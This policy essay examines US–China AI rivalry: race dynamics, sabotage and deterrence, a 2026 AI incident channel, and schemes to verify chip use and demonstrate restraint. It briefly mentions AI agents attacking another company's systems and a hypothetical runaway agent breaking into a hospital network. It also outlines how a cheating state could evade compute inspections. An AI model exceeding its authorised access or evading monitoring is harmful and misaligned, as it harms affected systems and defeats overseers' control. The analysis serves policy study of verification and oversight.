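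Export controls therefore reduce the danger if hostility is mild or if they keep China too far behind to have a real chance, but they may increase it if they leave a hostile China close enough to gamble. Bessent's "many years behind" would put China in the table's first row. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which would put China nearer the second row.

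Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with fairly mild hostility, neither state builds its most powerful version while each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If researchers cut that chance to 16%, both states build it at every stage and the overall danger rises. Further reductions in that chance lower the danger, because both states are already taking the risk. Lower hostility never increases the danger in the model, and no other factor examined in the paper helps as reliably.

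The model assumes that each state knows how far along the other is, which is rarely true. American fear of a German bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project, though Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too little in safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. In that paper's model, openness about capabilities usually reduces the danger. The exception is a race that even a small lead is likely to decide, because two states that discover they are close will then drop their precautions to win. Advocates of a national AGI project believe they are in this kind of race.

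### Sabotage instead of a counter-build

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to sabotage it instead of copying it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that the great powers already deter one another in this way. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil its training runs. They could then openly attack its power supply and, finally, bomb its data centres. The paper advises governments to make this escalation ladder clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It opposes an American Manhattan Project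 for AI partly because China could see it from space and would respond.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. If so, China would have good reason to attack before the United States succeeded. Racing would also leave less time to make the system controllable, and the few people who controlled it could escape democratic checks. The assumptions used to justify the race therefore imply that it is very dangerous. If they are wrong, there is less to fear and less to gain by racing. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would be better off holding back as long as each trusted the other to do so, like the two AI developers in the earlier example when the danger of disaster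 was 20%.

Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned its comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government threatened with nuclear retaliation knows what would trigger it, but nobody can say which training run would make an AI system decisive. Mueller and other RAND researchers later argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI could cause a major war in several ways, including a preventive attack, but probably won't.

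A rough calculation shows why a government might not sabotage a rival's project. Suppose it would lose 1,000 units of value if the rival gained a decisive advantage, and thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing this. The attack also has a 5% chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 2,000 units, an expected loss of 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the government thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb to retaliate with, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear weapons sites and decided against it. A covert cyberattack is less likely to start a war, so it would be worthwhile even against a project with a lower chance of success. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used one to damage Iran's enrichment machines around 2010, but they only delayed the programme.

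If an attack is unlikely, both the sabotage strategy and the warning in *The Manhattan Trap* are weaker. If neither government expects the other to strike, the threat will not stop either from building.

### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the current dialogue began during trade negotiations in September 2026. The two chief trade negotiators, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, set it up and held the first session that month, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit, both governments announced another session for November and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*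 reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to call it AI. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

The channel is meant for accidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it might be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

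An early warning could be evidence that an attack was an accident. Suppose a runaway American agent gets into a Chinese hospital's network and Washington tells Beijing before anyone there has noticed. If a government whose agent had escaped would give such a warning 80% of the time, and a government that had ordered the attack only 20% of the time, China should raise its estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If China found the intruder first, both kinds of government would say it was an accident, so the claim would be almost no evidence. A convincing warning would also have to include technical details that reveal what the agent can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

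In a speech shortly before the November summit, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If that happens, each side could learn which dangers the other takes seriously, though not how strong its unreleased models are.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip controls took effect. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This version is vaguer and does not mention the armed forces.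 According to China's account, the two countries will cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The published accounts give no opening date or scope for the incident channel.

Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Promises like these address the fear that a machine will start a war that neither government wants. Even an aggressor would not want such a war, so the promises are believable, but for the same reason a rival cannot use them to judge whether a government is an aggressor. Outsiders also cannot check whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or only approved it.

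Neither the dialogue nor the summit addressed what the chips and models are for. Beijing's account left out chip controls, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

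## Proposals to verify computing power and demonstrate restraint

Neither the United States nor China can check what the other's AI chips are used for, though outsiders can estimate how many there are. Some researchers propose inspections and devices that would show what the chips are computing. Others ask how a state that expected to gain overwhelming power from AI could convince its rivals that it would not use that power against them.

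### What outsiders can count

AI chips share some of the features that made battleships easy to count. Few companies can make the best ones, and they are expensive. A large training run needs thousands of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

Sales figures give a first estimate of how many chips a country has bought. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the average price was between $10,000 and $25,000 (an invented range), China bought between 96,000 and 240,000 of these chips.

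Electricity supply gives another estimate of how many chips a data centre holds. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was fighting air pollution from xAI's data centre in Memphis, published thermal images of the site. They showed heat coming from 33 of its 35 gas turbines, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were on. The 33 turbines could produce about 400 megawatts. A chip of the kind xAI used needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the turbines could run about 280,000 chips at full power or 140,000 at half power. The images could not show how hard the turbines were working, and the site also drew some power from the grid. xAI said it had about 200,000 chips there. The images contradicted the mayor's claim but left the number of chips uncertain by a factor of two.

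Both methods work badly for smuggled chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A senator's office cited in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* said reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, those transactions would cover more than 26,000 chips, about thirteen times as many as DeepSeek said it had used to train its V3 model.

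Better software also makes a count of chips go out of date. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same chips could do the work of eight times as many after two years (the range implies 3 to 28 times). A fixed limit on chips would therefore weaken faster than the 1922 limits on battleship tonnage, because battleships did not improve that quickly.

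Even an exact count would not show what the chips were used for. Suppose an outsider knows that a data centre ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Those roughly 3 × 10²⁶ calculations could have gone into any of these uses (the figures are invented).

| What the chips did | What 90 days of work would provide |
|---|---|
| Trained one model | A model trained with three times the computing power that a US order of 2023 required companies to report |
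| Answered questions from the public | A chatbot for 50 million people at once, if each chip can serve 500 |
| Ran agents that search software for flaws | Two million agents, at 20 per chip, finding flaws to repair or to exploit |
| Spent four-fifths of their time on the chatbot and one-fifth on training | A chatbot for 40 million people, and a fifth of the training run |

Either a defensive or an aggressive state could own this data centre, so the count should hardly change a rival's view of the owner's intentions. But the rival does learn from the count how much it could lose if those intentions were bad.

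### Finding the chips and checking their work

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first locate the chips. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which can be hard to spot and can work together over long distances. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. These inspections could start at once, but only if governments allowed them.

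A chip could also prove its location remotely. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because another machine in Singapore could then use the key to answer for the chip in Beijing.

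Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. In "compute accounting", a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the owner shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for a violation. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days to account for over 90 days. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 2 million chip-days. If inspectors confirm 95% of the record, 450,000 chip-days remain unexplained, far too few for a forbidden run. But an owner with five such data centres could combine their unexplained time, 2.25 million chip-days, for one forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

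Confirming the record is difficult too. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted to keep that work secret. They could try to detect training from the chips' electricity use, but a determined government could probably disguise it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. If inspectors allowed fast connections only within groups of 128 chips, each group could still run a chatbot but could not take an efficient part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables to check this, but they would not need to see the code. Training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model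 that already existed.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say an inspector has to check both that the declared uses of chips are what their owner claims and that there are no undeclared uses. Their paper covers work that takes thousands of chips for several months and proposes six layers of verification.

| Layer | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
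|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What each chip computed | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a state | A rival may distrust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether that data fits the declared work | Needs research, but some versions could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
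| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips | Inspectors probably need separate, trusted computers to repeat some of the work |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that employees know about | Mostly ready | A secret project may employ few people, all of them loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what employees say | Mostly ready | People may lie successfully |
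| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers of verification are valuable because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation (an invented figure) and they worked independently, a cheat would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. On the same assumptions, a cheat would escape the other three, which rely on people, 12.5% of the time. Those three may not be independent, because a small, loyal staff can defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

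Verification can also succeed without making anyone safer. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an inspector confirms that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of calculations, someone still has to show that such a model is harmless.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting around the transparency–security trade-off by building verification into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. That processor could confirm that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train without revealing the exact amount or anything about the model's design. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key, and it could also destroy the chip.

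States could also use the device to enforce rules. For example, it could block large training jobs that lack a licence and require several governments to approve any change to the rules. A government could then partly bind its successors, which Jervis thought leaders could not do. However, a country able to make chips could still leave the agreement by making chips without the device.

A rival would have to trust whoever made the device. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival states could design the device together, or that each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

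Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a manufacturer that had tampered with 1,000 devices, and a 99% chance if it had tampered with 5,000. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model would need many altered devices, so sampling would probably catch it. But one altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

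Even perfect devices would deter cheating only if other states could respond in time. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an agreement could hold if a cheat had at most a 75% chance of winning the race before others reacted. They assume that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and that winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. If keeping the balance is worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0, a cheat with a 75% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe expects 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is barely more than it would get by complying. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 90%, it expects about 1.2 and has a clear incentive to cheat.

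Petrie and colleagues think a secure version could take several years to develop. Even with better engineering, it could not tell whether someone searching for software flaws meant to repair or exploit them, so it would not have settled the argument about Mythos.

### Signals that an aggressor would copy

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the possibility that the United States will develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries. They doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is achievable, but a rival that expects America to get one might attack first. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to destroy or subjugate a rival ("trampling"). They think showing this would mainly serve America's own interest, because a preventive war would be disastrous even if America won.

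They describe two problems with promises of this kind. The first is the "power shift" problem, in which a state that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently once they cannot. A penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. The second is the "type shift" problem, in which a state's intentions change. Besides the usual risk of a change of government, the same leaders may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

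Patell and Guest take their four kinds of costly signal from Kai Quek, who ran several of the experiments on signalling described earlier.

| Cost | When the state pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No. The money is gone either way. |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | No. It pays the same whether or not it attacks. |
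| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would embarrass it if broken | Only if the embarrassment outweighs the gain from attacking |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost by behaving in a certain way | A deposit that it gets back if it doesn't attack | Only if the deposit outweighs the gain from attacking |

A sunk cost can work as a signal in an ordinary crisis if a determined state is more willing to bear it than a bluffing one. It fails here because an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. In an invented example, a rival will attack now unless it sees a signal, and the leading state would lose 20 in that war. Avoiding the war would give the leading state a decisive advantage. An aggressive state would gain 100 by using that advantage to attack, while a restrained state would gain nothing.

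| Cost of the signal | Restrained state's result if it pays | Aggressive state's result if it pays and attacks later | Who would rather pay than fight now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | +90 | Both |
| 30 | −30 | +70 | Only the aggressive state |
| 130 | −130 | −30 | Neither |

No price would lead only the restrained state to send the signal. At a price of 10, the rival learns nothing from the signal, and at 30 the signal would be evidence of aggression. A state could therefore do harm by choosing a gesture only because it is expensive.

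A deposit changes the calculation because the cost depends on what the state does later. Suppose it hands over 110 and gets it back only if it never attacks. A restrained state loses nothing. An aggressive state would gain 100 and forfeit 110 by attacking, so it holds back too. The deposit does not reveal which kind of state paid it, but the rival no longer needs to know. (An aggressive state would refuse to pay a large enough deposit, and so reveal itself, if it would rather fight now than have its advantage and leave it unused. It might feel that way if it expected its rival to catch up.)

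The power shift problem could undermine this solution. If AI raises the gain from attacking to 1,000, a deposit of 110 is far too small. A public pledge has the same problem, and the penalty for breaking it is less certain. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gains from it, and a country that dominates the world has less reason to care what foreigners think.

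Numbers can also illustrate the type shift problem. Suppose the rival would also lose 20 in a preventive war, and would lose 200 if it were trampled. It should attack if it sees more than a 10% chance of being trampled. If each change of government carried a 5% chance of an aggressive turn, the chance of at least one such turn over three changes would be 14%, and the rival would attack even if it were sure of the present government's good intentions.

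Patell and Guest apply this formula even to a pledge with a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state. Their argument is weaker there, because a government that turned aggressive would still have reason to keep the pledge. It would break the pledge only if it wanted dominance more than the people who set the penalty had expected.

### Removing the ability to attack

A state could avoid these difficulties by making an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". The state could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave.

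This sort of guarantee would have several gaps. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. An AI that never works on weapons might still make a scientific discovery that someone else could use to build one. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its limits on to the next, but then they might be unable to correct a mistake, and a malicious government could use the same method to make its own principles permanent.

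The limits could instead be built into the weapons. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. They would be a modern version of Jervis's fixed guns. A simpler design would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace. But rivals would have to confirm that these limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that they covered most of the arsenal. The weapons would also have to detect attacks correctly, even if their owner faked one to unlock them or an enemy hid a real one to keep them locked.

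Patell and Guest also suggest two penalties that would take valuable assets from the United States as well as damage its reputation. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. Alternatively, a mechanism could automatically cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a false alarm that cut power to a military data centre would be much more dangerous than one that restored sanctions.

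Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept such arrangements today. Their more ordinary proposals include appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Even these need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which could exclude an AI-enabled attack that ends within a day and involves no soldiers. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might infer that such weapons were coming.

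### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest agree that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage and use it. Many people are pessimistic about restraint because they imagine such a rival. Patell and Guest reply that real rivals don't know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or whether it would use it against them. Rivals may also expect to catch up later, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then.

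The arithmetic supports these proposals. Suppose a rival puts these three chances at 60%, 50% and 50%. It then estimates a 15% chance of being trampled, above the 10% at which it should attack. If the United States can reduce the third chance from 50% to 30%, the overall chance falls to 9%, and the rival holds back. A rival certain of the first two would hold back only if the third fell below 10%.

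Secret systems are a harder test for limits on AI, because the limits would apply only to the systems that America declares. Suppose the limits remove all danger from those systems. If the rival attributed a third of its original 15% risk to secret projects, a 5% risk would remain, and it would hold back. If it attributed four-fifths to them, a 12% risk would remain, and it would attack.

Inspections can lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a secret system exists, but they cannot prove that there is none. If the rival sees a 20% chance of a hidden project, and a search would find such a project 70% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimate to 7%. If the project's owner knows where the inspectors will look and the search would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 17%. Before 2003, Iraq's record of hiding things similarly made the lack of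 evidence unconvincing. Smuggled chips, old stockpiles and more efficient training would make a search for hidden AI less reliable.

Patell and Guest's argument is also weaker if the rival's doubts about secret projects and about America's intentions are connected. A government that wants to dominate others has more reason to hide a system, so a rival that suspects a secret project will also think worse of America's intentions. Partial reassurance therefore seems most promising while powerful AI still needs a great many chips and large buildings and a rival has reasonably good information about both.

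### Official steps by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the official steps that were furthest along aimed to stop Chinese buyers from getting American chips. The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory system for exported advanced AI chips. On 3 December it got the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, but it was not yet law.

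The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman who sponsored the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

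Fleet Intelligence collects data from servers and sends it to Nvidia, so that customers can show American auditors which chips they have and where. On newer chips, it can confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as xAI had claimed for Memphis alone. Nvidia also planned physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company had announced no penalties for customers that failed to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no timetable, and that a chip's location does not show who is using it.

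The March text of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its requirement. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text called for "periodic" rather than surprise inspections, which could give companies time to remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. Whistleblowers could help, and in May the Senate passed a separate bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, though the House still had to approve it.

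China and the United States had made less progress on checking each other. Their mechanism for reporting AI accidents was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the two presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. The voluntary White House Accord did not require checks on the American side either. The companies said only that they "believe" each of them "should" set up controls and audits, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

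Researchers from the two countries had gone further than their governments. On 24 November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discussed three approaches to verification that could complement one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They said the methods varied in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research, testing and work with officials and companies.

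The American measures would do little to reassure China, because they would help Washington find American chips in Malaysia or Singapore without letting Beijing check a data centre in Texas. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden controls in its chips, and software that reports to an American company for American auditors is unlikely to ease that suspicion. The same technology could help both sides only if China helped design and inspect it, and if it also covered chips in the United States.
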